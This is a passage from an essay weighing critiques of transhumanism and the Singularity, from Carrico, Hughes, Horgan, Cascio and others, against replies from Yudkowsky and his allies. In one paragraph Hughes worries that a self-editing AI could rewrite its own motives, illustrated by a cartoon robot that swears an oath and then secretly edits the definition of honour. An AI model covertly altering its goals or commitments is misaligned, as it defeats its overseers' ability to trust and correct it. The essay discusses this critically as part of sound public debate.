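In the last step, a small group takes the duty on itself. Anissimov called the Singularity Institute the only organisation pursuing altruistic superintelligence in a structured way. Carrico thought this turned public safety into a race between good and bad programmers, in which the public had no say. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had already accused the institute of ignoring the political process. He quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", so on this point,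 at least, Carrico was criticising a view the institute really held.

Carrico's argument was weaker when he traced Friendly AI back to network security. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is older than computer viruses, and one reader of Carrico's blog objected that fearing viruses is different from fearing agents. Friendly AI and network security do pose similar engineering problems. A critic of Anissimov at The New Atlantis, who had studied both AI and computer security, found it laughable that anyone would promise "friendly" software when nobody could yet keep malware off servers running simple blogs. But if it is that hard to guarantee how complex software will behave, people who expect very powerful software have more reason to worry about it.

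### Mainstream futurology

Carrico used "futurology" for forecasting and scenario writing that presents wishes or sales talk as prediction. Most people encounter it in a duller form than the Superlative kind, and he found plenty of it in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. He accepted foresight, since every real discipline models how something behaves and so produces expectations, but he objected to the "trend", which he regarded as a story told with hindsight and then projected forward as advice. A consultant who announces a trend towards self-service checkouts, for instance, is also encouraging shops to buy them. He thought scenarios were like science fiction without the plot or the characters, and that a report with four of them still gave readers only a few options chosen by established interests.

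Superlative futurists exaggerate more than advertisers and mainstream forecasters do, and promise different things. An advertiser of anti-ageing cream promises younger skin, whereas a Superlative futurist promises that the customer may never have to die. Mainstream forecasters make short-term predictions for investors, while Superlative futurists make long-term predictions for believers, who often join organisations with revered leaders.

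Carrico spent years on the smaller group because he thought its members stated openly what the larger group assumed. *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* compares this to reading Ayn Rand, the novelist of radical capitalism, to understand free-market policy. Officials who carry out such policies rarely quote her and may never have read her, but she expresses their outlook without compromise. He likewise saw the Extropians as a concentrated form of the optimism of the 1990s internet boom. In an article IEET published in November 2007, he made five charges against Superlative talk, the fifth being that it shows in extreme form the irrationality of ordinary talk about global development. P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* quotes another of his reasons, that most reactionary movements of modern times began as marginal subcultures convinced they held the keys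 to history.

An extreme case can suggest what to look for in a moderate one, but it cannot prove it is there. A World Bank economist may overestimate growth without wishing to escape death. Carrico relies more on similarities of tone than on evidence about what such economists believe. The boundary between the two groups has also blurred since he drew it, because people who sell AI products while predicting superintelligence make both kinds of promise.

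### The "supernative" mirror image

Carrico thought bioconservatives resembled the Superlative futurists they oppose on almost everything. He called the bioconservative position "supernative" because its defenders treat human nature as fixed and native to us. He argued that the natural past they want to preserve is as imaginary as the futurists' glorious future, and that both groups want to impose an imagined condition on future generations.

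He also accused both sides of deciding for other people, transhumanists by defining which abilities count as enhanced and bioconservatives by defining which count as natural. He argued that both let a self-appointed elite override what informed, uncoerced people want for their own bodies, and he called both positions eugenic in effect. This is unfair to transhumanists such as Hughes, who wanted enhancement to be an individual choice. Recommending a treatment, unlike banning it, leaves people free to decide for themselves.

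Carrico had a better case when he said that supernative writers tend to believe Superlative promises. C. S. Lewis feared a future elite of "Conditioners" with complete scientific control over human nature. He assumed that such control was possible, as did the enthusiasts he opposed. On Carrico's account, the two sides argue about designer babies and clone armies, which one side dreads and the other desires, while the modest therapies that people actually want get less attention.

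Not every bioconservative fits this description. *“Superintelligence” as Caricature* (2026), a conference paper that calls itself a bioconservative critique, starts from Nick Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "something like skill at prediction, planning, and means-end reasoning in general". It argues that this describes what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. This argument gives a reason to doubt the Superlative picture, and it is close to Carrico's complaint that AI's champions confuse intelligence with problem-solving.

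### Infinite attributes and finite machines

Carrico also used an argument from theology to charge that Superlative aims were incoherent. An omniscient being knows everything it will ever do. If it is also omnipotent, it can do something other than what it foresaw. If it does, its knowledge was false, and if it cannot, it is not omnipotent. If the being is also good, it would seem to have no excuse for allowing suffering that it knew about and could prevent. Carrico concluded that a "humanity become Godlike" would face the same difficulties, and that people would remain finite and still need one another, whatever their technology.

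The argument depends on the word "all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* defines omniscience as complete or maximal knowledge, so an omniscient being must know every truth, including those about its own future actions. A superintelligent machine only has to outperform every human, which requires only finite ability because human abilities are finite. This definition of superintelligence does not produce the theologians' contradiction, because it does not require the machine to know its own future actions. A chess program, for example, can beat every living champion without computing in advance what it will play twenty moves later.

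Writers on the Singularity usually define superintelligence by comparison. According to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes human-level AI from "AI+", which is above human level, and "AI++", which is far above it. *A Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem*, a 2024 presentation, instead applies the old puzzle about God's attributes to a "godlike" superintelligence and treats omniscience as the theologians' name for the same subject. This requires adding a maximum, which Chalmers's definition does not include.

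Carrico acknowledged that no machine could be literally omniscient. He claimed that people's passion for superintelligence comes from a wish for the infinite. Perhaps it often does, but people can attach an incoherent wish to something that is possible. He also wrote that Superlative outcomes are, strictly speaking, unachievable because they aim at transcendence. This follows from his definition of "Superlative", so it is not evidence about whether anyone will build a machine smarter than people.

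The objection succeeds against absolute claims, and some believers made it themselves. A commenter on *A Superlative Schema* quoted the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick telling the Extropians' mailing list that immortality in the sense of "can't die, won't die" was a contradiction for anything made of parts. A promise to give everyone everything they want fails because people want incompatible things, a reason that doesn't involve infinity. A superintelligence might find a compromise that two divorcing parents had missed, but it could not give each of them sole custody of the same child. This part of the argument mattered most to Carrico, who suspected that people hoped for a technical way around politics.

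### Anissimov embraces the three aims

In 2007, Anissimov defended transhumanism by presenting it as modest. He wrote that transhumanists wanted healthier, longer lives and better living standards, and that most of them had no strong attachment to a particular outcome. Carrico replied that hundreds of millions of people wanted those things, but transhumanist organisations had attracted only a few thousand members in twenty years. He inferred that these organisations must stand for something more specific. His example was Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", a favourite among transhumanists, in which a man called Jack describes the coming Singularity as unimaginable and then promises immortality, a headband for talking to computers and a private asteroid covered in mansions.

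Two years later, Anissimov embraced the specific version. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* quotes him calling Carrico's three terms "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He proposed that researchers find the mechanisms of ageing and counteract them faster than they did damage. An intelligence smarter than humans in every domain seemed possible to him, though it might take decades or longer. Programmable, self-copying machines would supply the abundance. He thought success "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing and avoided disasters such as a global fundamentalist dictatorship, but he did not guarantee it within his lifetime.

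Carrico replied that if Anissimov meant only that medicine, software and manufacturing should improve, almost everybody already agreed, and nobody needed to join a movement to say so. If Anissimov meant more than that, he was borrowing the prestige of this work for a project that the people doing it did not share. Carrico denied that the three aims were goals, because a goal should affect what someone does next. Hearing that medicine will one day deliver thousand-year lives does not help a doctor treat a disease. He thought such statements served mainly to show who belonged to the group. He also thought they did harm, because loose talk about "playing god" made useful medical research harder to fund, and fantasies about nanotechnology made the real technology harder to regulate.

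But the dilemma leaves out aims that go well beyond present practice and still guide research. Repairing the damage of ageing faster than it accumulates is a definite target, and a scientist who accepts it will choose different experiments from one who studies a single disease. Carrico had more or less admitted this in 2007, when he said that the SENS programme should simply call itself healthcare, so he could not also hold that its aim had no practical content. His complaint about inevitability was better founded, because Anissimov's proviso, "as long as civilization continues to progress", covers most of what people would have to argue about and pay for.

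### Cannon's transhumanism without superlatives

Lincoln Cannon, who thought transhumanism could do without its exaggerations, pointed out in 2009 that Carrico's criticism does not apply to every theology, since some believers worship a God who is still advancing. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) had described his own faith in a God who "progresses in knowledge and power" and never reaches an absolute end. Like superintelligence, such a God avoids the theologians' contradiction because he keeps becoming greater without ever becoming the greatest possible.

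Cannon then applied the same argument to Carrico, whose stress on human finitude seemed to him another absolute. He wrote that he had experienced the infinite at least as often as the finite, and that neither had ever been complete. This is a statement of faith and would not persuade someone who lacked it, but it shows that a transhumanist can reject perfection and still want to keep exceeding present limits indefinitely.

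Cannon also did not accept that only technoprogressivism would be left without the superlatives, since a theology without superlatives does not turn into humanism. He thought a different aesthetic would remain, with myths that could move people who would otherwise do nothing. He expected something like transhumanism or Mormonism to outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". Carrico did not object to religion or myth as a private source of meaning, but he did not want either to set public policy. Cannon, by contrast, valued them partly for their power to organise people.

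## The charge that the Singularity is a religious belief

Cannon hoped that myths would move people to act, but James Hughes worried about a myth that led people to think they didn't need to. He compared the Singularity movement with millennialism, the belief in an imminent, total transformation of the world that brings salvation or ruin. Carrico's scheme of divine attributes was about what believers wanted, while Hughes was more concerned with what their beliefs would lead them to do about dangerous machines.

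### The techno-Rapture

Hughes made the comparison in "The Politics of Transhumanism", presented in November 2001. He had noticed that people on the Extropians' mailing list tended to dismiss the possible catastrophes of new technology as easy to fix or worth the risk. He thought their faith in a coming Singularity helped explain this attitude. Hughes called the Singularity a "vision of techno-Rapture" for secular, alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals imagine it, God lifts the faithful off the earth and leaves everyone else behind.

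Hughes thought the comparison also explained why the Singularity appealed to libertarians. They wanted the world to change completely but distrusted governments, the usual means of changing it. Like the Second Coming, he wrote, the Singularity "does not require any specific collective action". An Extropian could prepare for it alone, by keeping up with the latest technology and becoming posthuman as early as possible. Hughes thought this version of the future would raise up a technically skilled elite and most likely wipe out everybody else.

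Hughes's phrase "relatively powerless" doesn't fit his own figures very well. In the 2002 poll of the Extropian list, 30 per cent of respondents earned less than $10,000 a year, but 24 per cent earned $100,000 or more, and he presumed that many of the poorest were students.

On 6 January 2002, Hughes posted a link to the paper on the same mailing list and asked for comments because he was preparing it for publication. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in less than two hours.

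### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) first argues that, because Singularitarians gave specific technical reasons for their belief, Hughes should have shown that those reasons were insufficient before suggesting that religious fervour made up the difference. Hughes had relied on a 1997 paper by John Bozeman, a scholar of religion and technology, but Yudkowsky found that it mentioned the Singularity only in passing and without evidence. Crockford's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, draws on Bozeman's paper mostly for its accounts of eugenics and of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them.

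Yudkowsky also denied that an old religious wish counts against a new technical claim. People believed in winged angels and wanted to fly long before the Wright brothers built an airplane, and he thought technology might also fulfill the wish to live forever. In his view, a desire to change the whole world for the better was evidence of millenarian thinking only if the critic could show that the change was not feasible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks something is impossible because people have long dreamed of it. But people also dreamed for centuries of perpetual-motion machines, so the Wright brothers' success is no reason to think that any particular wish is about to come true.

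He scorned the claim that the Singularity required no collective action. "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" he asked. The institute's publications and mailing list also contradicted the idea of an elite that escapes while everyone else dies. He could think of only two people who had argued for saving themselves first, and said that Singularitarian groups soon marginalised such people for having no interest in working with others.

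In the rest of the reply, Yudkowsky accused Hughes of criticizing the wrong people. He argued that belief in the Singularity did not make people careless, since he had been perhaps the most worried participant in an earlier debate on the Extropian list about runaway nanomachines. He also rejected Hughes's definition of the Singularity as a rupture caused by several technologies together. For the institute, nanotechnology mattered only if it helped produce greater-than-human intelligence. Its supporters were a separate group from the Extropians and included progressives such as the novelist Damien Broderick and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

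Hughes answered the next day, and Yudkowsky's second message quotes him at length. Hughes wished he had paid more attention to Yudkowsky's work, but insisted that "millennial" was a sociological observation rather than an insult, and admitted to having millennial longings himself. He then distinguished two kinds of believer, which he described more fully in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse until a saviour intervenes, and generally think people cannot change the timing or the outcome. Post-millennialists think people must first build the better world themselves. Among Christians, that belief inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol, and attempts to establish theocracy. Hughes considered Yudkowsky a post-millennialist.

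This classification undid part of Hughes's original argument, because if Yudkowsky believed the good outcome depended on hard work, the Singularity did not excuse him from acting. Yudkowsky still refused the label. He argued that if Hughes meant only the universal hope for a better world, Hughes should choose another word, because the paper had used "millennial apocalyptic" to explain beliefs that Hughes considered false and harmful.

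Hughes and Yudkowsky meant different things by collective action. Hughes wanted public action through movements, legislatures and regulators. Yudkowsky meant the work of his research institute, and he described human politics as "a temporary means to a transhuman end". He was right that the institute's staff were working together for a purpose, but Hughes could reasonably say that the public had no part in that work.

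Hughes issued a revised version of the paper in March 2002. The January version had traced the Singularity idea to a millenarian impulse common to many cultures. The March version called the belief "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among millenarian movements, and attributed only part of its popularity to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. Hughes kept the reference to a techno-Rapture and the sentence about collective action. He now explained why the idea was popular rather than where it came from, which he could do without first refuting the technical case.

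### Religious and secular ancestors

Calling a belief religious can mean that it descends from religion, that people hold it to satisfy religious wishes, or that it leads them into the errors of judgement typical of end-time movements. Any of these could be true without the others. A historian could establish descent by showing that the people who developed the idea took it from religious sources. If people held the belief to satisfy religious wishes, their opinions would follow their hopes more closely than the evidence. A critic who alleges errors of judgement needs a record of mistakes that lean in one direction, or of precautions that believers neglected.

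In 2012 Hughes published a history of the idea in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, with a title ending in the dates 1626–2030. It opens with ancient hopes of immortality and starts the modern history with Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis*, whose scientists try to prolong life, restore youth and make new species. Next come Enlightenment writers who expected reason to conquer death, such as the Marquis de Condorcet and William Godwin. In the 1920s the British Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal added the ideas of choosing genes and building cyborg bodies for living in space. The Extropians follow, and then the Singularitarians, whom Hughes calls a "millennialist spinoff sect".

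Hughes accepts an older thesis that the Enlightenment's faith in progress was a secular form of Christian hopes for the end of the world. The direct evidence that belief in the Singularity has similar roots is patchier. The futurist John Smart openly compared his idea of a worldwide mind with the "Omega Point" of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association listed parallels between the Singularity and the Millennium. But they may have noticed the resemblance after meeting the idea elsewhere. Many of the movement's forerunners were also socialists who saw little value in religion, and *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanists' plans for world order since the early twentieth century, traces a socialist and liberal tradition that aimed to replace a system of rival states.

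The Singularity's resemblance to religious stories is weak evidence that the idea came from them. An essay from the Social Science Research Council points out that stories about AI, like many Jewish and Christian ones, describe a period of upheaval followed by a new Eden. Hughes himself found the same pattern in Europe, India and China. If so many cultures have told this story, people may be inventing it independently.

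Belief in the Singularity could descend from religion and still be true. Hughes did not use its ancestry to dismiss his opponents, since he traced technoprogressivism to the same Enlightenment roots and hoped for an egalitarian movement with millennial energy. He was more worried about violent confrontation, which he thought was becoming more likely because every side believed humanity's fate was at stake. Apocalyptic Christians had begun to include human enhancement in their accounts of the last days, and in 2011 anarchists who attacked nanotechnology researchers named the Singularity Institute among their targets.

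### Wishes and forecasts

The best-known version of the claim about motives came from the science journalist John Horgan, in a special report on the Singularity published by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. According to the report's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editors mostly chose contributors who had not already taken sides. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quotes Horgan's conclusion that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and that scientists should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". He borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the novelist Ken MacLeod.

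Unlike Hughes in 2001, Horgan gave technical reasons before he diagnosed a motive. *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his later update of the article for Scientific American, explains that Singularitarians estimate the brain's power by counting electrical pulses. A quadrillion connections each handling ten pulses a second perform ten quadrillion operations a second, a rate some supercomputers already exceeded. But nobody knew how the pulses become memories and intentions, and each brain may encode them in its own way. Horgan concluded that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and move it to a computer.

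This is a serious objection to uploading, but it does not affect an AI that works differently from a brain. Developers built today's language models, for example, without solving the neural code. In IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, the philosopher John Messerly agreed that uploading seemed exceedingly difficult but rejected Horgan's view that belief in technological immortality comes from a yearning for transcendence.

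Horgan and Hughes both admitted to some of this yearning. In the updated article, Horgan, who was then 62 and had a bad knee, wrote that part of him very much wanted to believe. Hughes told an audience in 2007 that he had probably begun to believe in human-level AI when he was twelve, and that many people believed in it "for not entirely rational reasons". These admissions show that the motive exists, but not how strongly it influences people who also have arguments for their belief.

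One way to test the charge is to check forecasts against the Maes–Garreau law. The writer Kevin Kelly, who proposed the law, held that people tend to predict a wonderful technology for the latest date they could expect to live to see. If so, older forecasters should expect AI much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no relation between age and expected waiting time (a correlation of −0.017) in a collection of predictions from MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. *AI timeline predictions* describes another check, which subtracted the predicted wait from each forecaster's remaining life expectancy. The law implies results close to zero, but most differed from zero by decades. Over a third of the predictions instead put AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

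These results count against the simplest explanation, that people who fear death predict an earlier date because they hope to be saved. They don't test the influence of other wishes, such as a wish to live in important times. The forecasts are also about human-level AI in general, and a study of people who hope to upload their minds might have different results.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, complained in 2017 that critics had largely stopped looking for evidence of this kind. His Slate Star Codex post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* attacks a Boston Review essay that sorted futurists into four groups by whether they were optimists and whether they expected a Singularity. The essay described the wealth, race and sex of each group in detail, but Alexander could find no argument in it about whether a Singularity would happen or whether the future would be good.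 He added that it had the idea of the Singularity wrong, since it listed medical breakthroughs and cryonics as Singularity technologies.

Alexander also doubted that researchers on advanced AI and researchers on biased algorithms were enemies. He thought they were much like climate scientists who study flooded cities and colleagues who study stronger hurricanes, who do not oppose each other. He broke his own rule in places, for instance when he suggested that the essay's author cared about futurism only as a way to send "the right class signals", but he had argued about the content first.

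His complaint applies to Hughes's phrase about alienated enthusiasts, which describes a type of person, not machines. But the composition of a movement can still matter. If nearly everyone in it is young, male and well educated, they may overlook dangers that mainly threaten other people. A critic who suspects this has to name the danger and show that they overlooked it.

### Errors of judgement

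Hughes spoke at the Singularity Institute's own summit in San Francisco in September 2007. He began the talk, transcribed as *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), by granting most of what Yudkowsky had wanted critics to discuss. Hughes thought that self-willed machines more intelligent than people were very likely within fifty years. He also thought they would probably be very dangerous, because they might magnify the malice and stupidity of their owners or develop hostile aims of their own. He therefore did not need to refute the technical case before criticising how believers reasoned from it.

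Hughes complained that believers in the Singularity expected a happy ending. When pressed, they admitted that it might be a catastrophe, but they still wanted to proceed at full speed, saying they would make sure the AI was Friendly. Hughes compared the machine they expected to Jesus descending with a host of angels. He called it magical thinking to suppose that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab would solve all the world's problems.

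He considered Friendly AI a good project, but doubted that its results would last, because a mind able to edit itself might edit its motives. He illustrated this with a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill its human guests, then slips away to change the entry. He also expected machine minds to be very alien. His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt that he communicated with it, although he said they shared 60 per cent of their DNA.

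Hughes wanted people worried about AI to join the existing debate on computer security. That summer a network of hijacked computers called the Storm Worm had spread to as many as two million machines and begun to attack researchers who examined it. He proposed that governments and security firms extend their virus defences to detect self-willed software. He pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which some 40 countries agreed to restrict trade in weapons and technologies such as supercomputers. He suggested licences for dangerous abilities and government ownership of the most powerful systems. He also wanted people to enhance their own intelligence to keep up, and proposed income reforms for workers displaced by machines.

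The charge of optimism was unfair to Yudkowsky, whose worries had led him to Friendly AI. The charge about a few programmers was more accurate, and it resembled Carrico's complaint to Anissimov.

Hughes soon turned these complaints into a list. Hughes (2010), in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, names four biases that he had identified in the 2008 chapter:

- too much confidence in utopia
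- too much confidence in apocalypse
- fatalism about human effort
- a messianic belief that particular people or actions will save the world

Hughes attributed optimism and fatalism to Kurzweil. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who was certain that AI would cause "mega-deaths", combined pessimism with fatalism. Hughes found messianic thinking among some followers of the Singularity Institute.

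Almost everyone could be accused of one of the biases on the list. Forecasters may seem too optimistic if they expect a good outcome, too pessimistic if they expect a bad one, fatalistic if they think they can't affect it, and messianic if they think they can. Deciding whether someone is *too* pessimistic requires an independent estimate of the danger, which depends on the technical arguments. According to its abstract, the chapter *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* aims to help separate grounded assessments of risk from their "psycho-cultural baggage". For that purpose, the list is more useful for checking one's own thinking than for judging other people.

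Some transhumanists had questioned assumptions about inevitability and progress. Max More, the founder of the Extropians, said in 2002 that history since the Enlightenment made him "wary of all arguments to inevitability". In a declaration adopted in 2009, the board of Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association, warned that "not all change is progress". The Extropians' forecasts are harder to judge. The average date for the Singularity in their 2002 poll was 2017. It did not happen that year, but researchers at Google did publish the design that today's language models are based on.

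*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), a survey of 1,409 Americans by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, supports part of Hughes's theory. About a third of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetimes. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action to prevent them, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention.

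This is roughly Hughes's distinction between people who wait for the millennium and people who work for it. It suggests that apocalyptic belief alone does not make people passive, and that whom they hold responsible matters more. Billet also told the broadcaster DW that people who expect to play a personal role, and expect a utopia to follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. That resembles the complacency Hughes saw at the summit. But the survey sampled religious groups and non-religious Americans, and did not single out Singularitarians.

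### The nuclear war test

In the 2007 talk, Hughes offered a way to distinguish serious concern from millennialism. Singularitarians had asked him whether it was apocalyptic to worry about nuclear war. He said it was not, if the worry led people to work for arms control, diplomacy and international policing. But he thought that someone who was constantly certain nuclear war would happen had a psychological problem.

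The conduct of many of today's AI safety groups does not fit this charge. Alexander reported that people mainly interested in far-future AI organised the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, where participants signed principles that called for work on biased algorithms as well as superintelligence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Several governments have since set up institutes that test new models for dangerous abilities. The principles and the statement are not binding, but they are attempts to involve other people, and Hughes had found such attempts missing.

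The charge is harder to apply to MIRI. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses the kind of certainty that Hughes distrusted. But that certainty is conditional, and the book calls for a halt, which a fatalist would see no point in doing. The halt would require governments to agree on limits and inspect one another, much as in nuclear arms control. Hughes had told the summit that some technologies might need banning, and that it might not always be "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity". Yudkowsky has since gone further than Hughes did by calling for a halt.

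The companies that build the most capable systems do worse. Several of their leaders have warned that AI could be catastrophic while continuing to develop it, arguing in part that their own safety teams will handle it better than a rival's would. These teams are much larger than three people, but the plan still relies on a small group of experts the public did not choose.

Passing Hughes's test does not make a fear well founded. Christian post-millennialists built powerful institutions while they prepared for the kingdom of God, and a group could lobby for sensible treaties against a danger that does not exist. Conversely, a person who is certain of disaster may be right. The test can identify people whom a government could usefully work with, but the government would still have to examine their technical arguments to find out whether superintelligence is a danger.

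## One future or many, and who decides

Even a government convinced by those technical arguments would have to settle who should decide how to respond. Carrico's last distinction, which bears on this question, is between "futurity", the openness of a present that people share with others who disagree with them, and "The Future", a single imagined destination. It addresses what happens to politics when a group is sure where technical change ought to end, whereas his distinction between progress and destiny concerned how people talk about that change.

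### Futurity and birth

Carrico located futurity in the present, where many people with different aims act at once and respond to one another, so nobody can know how things will turn out. A council, a tenants' union and a developer may each have a plan for the same street, and the result will probably match none of them. "The Future" is a description that somebody gives from one position in such a dispute. Carrico compared it to a funhouse mirror that enlarges the describer's own hopes and fears. In *final thoughts from my class this term* (2017), he reminded his students that the work of building better futures happens "in the present world", where people compete and collaborate.

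Carrico took the idea largely from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She believed Western political thought dwelt too much on death, insecurity and scarcity, and she proposed "natality", the fact of being born, as a counterweight. New people keep arriving, and they can begin things that nobody foresaw. Every public act resembles a birth because it has consequences that the person acting cannot know. Carrico used this against futurists who announce that there are "No Limits!" If people can never foresee all the results of what they do, their ignorance is a limit that better technology will not remove.

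Natality makes it hard to forecast what people will want from AI or do about it, but it is much less of an obstacle to forecasting what a machine will be able to do. Similarly, nobody can predict what a newborn will do with her life, but an actuary can predict fairly well how many of this year's newborns will reach 80.

The idea of an open future also has an awkward history for a writer on the left. Carrico regarded "The Market" and "The Future" as almost the same fantasy. But *Just out of our reach* traces the principle of an always-open future to postwar debates in the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist organisation, and the Mont Pèlerin Society, an association of free-market thinkers. Extropians who believed in spontaneous order could also say that the future comes from many people pursuing their own plans. So Carrico needed more than openness to distinguish his politics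 from theirs, and he found it in Arendt's account of power.

### Power as acting together

Markell (2011), in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, quotes Arendt's contrast between strength, which one person can have alone, and power, which "springs up between men when they act together". In this sense, a crowd that refuses to leave a square has power and a lone gunman doesn't, however many people he can kill. Arendt thought that violence depends on instruments and destroys power, since people stop arguing about what to do when somebody produces a gun. Carrico added that people would lose their power just as surely if they all came to agree without question.

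Carrico thought futurists use "power" to mean an increase in what someone can do, such as thinking faster or living longer, and expect freedom to follow. On Arendt's account, it need not follow. A woman with a perfect memory and a lifespan of 300 years may still have no say in how her city is run. Carrico had nothing against greater capacities if people obtained them sustainably and shared them fairly, but he objected to treating a political conflict as a technical problem with a calculable solution.

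Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used "power" in the sense Carrico disliked when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He doubted whether humanity's political systems were mature enough to wield it. In Arendt's sense, nobody can hand power to humanity, because people have it only while they act together.

Arendt also distrusted the scientific advisers who were gaining influence over governments in her time. Some prided themselves on being able to "think the unthinkable", and she replied that the trouble was "that they do not think". She wanted scientists to take part in politics, but as citizens. In an essay on space travel, she argued that questions about what a scientific achievement means for people "must be answered in terms of common sense and in everyday language". Carrico concluded that scientists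 must explain their work well enough for the people it affects to judge it, even if this slows the work.

### From one outcome to rule by experts

Carrico spread his political argument over several parts of the 2013 essay and some earlier blog posts. Assembled, it goes like this:

1. Many Singularitarians identify with the outcome they predict. They name themselves after it, join organisations devoted to it and feel at home in it.
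2. In doing so, they stop identifying with the varied people who share the world with them now.
3. People who want something else then look like obstacles, and acquire names such as "Luddite" or "Deathist".
4. Nobody asks an obstacle for its opinion, so the outcome is no longer open to discussion and only the means are left to settle.
5. Experts know more about the means than the public does.
6. The group therefore prefers direction by experts to public deliberation.

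The argument explains some of the hostility between Carrico and his opponents. He observed that what a critic sees as close reading may feel like hate speech to a member of the subculture that produced the text.

But many movements have taken the first three steps without reaching the last. Campaigners for women's suffrage named themselves after a single outcome and often regarded their opponents as obstacles. They still had to persuade voters and legislators, because only a legislature could give them the vote. A group can skip persuasion only if it can bring about the outcome by itself, and some Singularitarians believed a group could do that with AI. Nick Tarleton had told Carrico that who built a powerful AI first might matter more than what the wider society wanted. The argument is therefore strongest against people who identify with an outcome and think a few programmers could produce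 it.

### Jones and Cascio on the missing alternatives

Richard Jones, the Sheffield physicist, argued that transhumanists had too little imagination, though they sometimes accused critics like him of wanting to restrain it. He said they held one fixed vision, already rather dated, and could not conceive of the many other possible futures. He thought futurism was about the hopes and fears of the present, which is why old forecasts of flying cars and silver jumpsuits look comical. Carrico agreed, and pointed out that books published years apart described the same robots, nanotechnology and uploaded minds, and featured much the same people.

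Jones was right about how narrow the vision was, though its age does not refute it, since a vision can stay the same for decades because it is correct. Yudkowsky's 2001 plans involved deliberately designing a mind's goals, whereas the language models that arrived two decades later learned most of their abilities from enormous amounts of ordinary writing.

A critic at The New Atlantis made a seemingly opposite complaint, that transhumanists describe progress only as the removal of limits and have no idea what people should progress towards "other than more progress". Both complaints can be true, because the movement's writers were specific about devices but vague about what people would do all day once they had them.

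Jamais Cascio objected that stories about the Singularity left out human choice, which was among the things that upset him most about the idea. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) makes this charge against both sides. Enthusiasts said that resistance was futile, and opponents who wanted to ban the technologies also presumed that people were "merely victims of momentous change". In an interview reported in *Jamais Cascio on the Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), he adapted a line about revolution usually credited to the anarchist Emma Goldman: "if I can't dance, I don't want to be a part of the singularity".

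Cascio instead proposed working with several futures at once. He explained the method in a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, where Hughes also spoke, and IEET published the talk. He and two colleagues had made four scenarios by combining the possible answers to two questions about the next decade of information technology.

| | Tools that add to the real world | Systems that model a world |
|---|---|---|
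| Focused on the individual | Lifelogging: devices record everything a person says and does | Virtual worlds: people work and play as online characters |
| Focused on the surroundings | Augmented reality: information appears over whatever a person is looking at | Mirror worlds: detailed digital maps track the physical world |

Cascio told the audience that scenarios "are not predictions, they're provocations", meant for testing plans. More intelligent software would be useful in all four scenarios, and each could in time lead to a Singularity. Each could also become a dystopia if some people had far more access to information, and control over it, than others. The comparison supports his point about choice, because whether the same technology turns out well or badly depends on who controls it.

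Carrico changed his mind about this method, or at least about its value. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), he called Cascio his favourite professional futurist because Cascio insisted on multiple scenarios that were "never specifically predictive". Five years later he attacked the use of scenarios, even in reports that offered four of them. He did not mention Cascio in that passage, but Cascio's table also contains four. The later criticism has some force, since three people chose the two questions, and the public doesn't reject the technology in any of the resulting worlds. Still, a reader can notice a missing possibility more easily when given four scenarios than when given a single confident forecast.

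### Steering an irreversible event

Transhumanists have replied that they never considered the outcome fixed. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, called Jones's charge of technological determinism a "strawman". He cited David Wood's reply to Jones that the determinists were a vocal part of the movement but far from all of it. The Transhumanist Declaration, as quoted in The New Atlantis, calls for "forums where people can constructively discuss what should be done". Singularitarians had an even clearer answer, since designing a Friendly AI would be pointless if nobody could affect the result.

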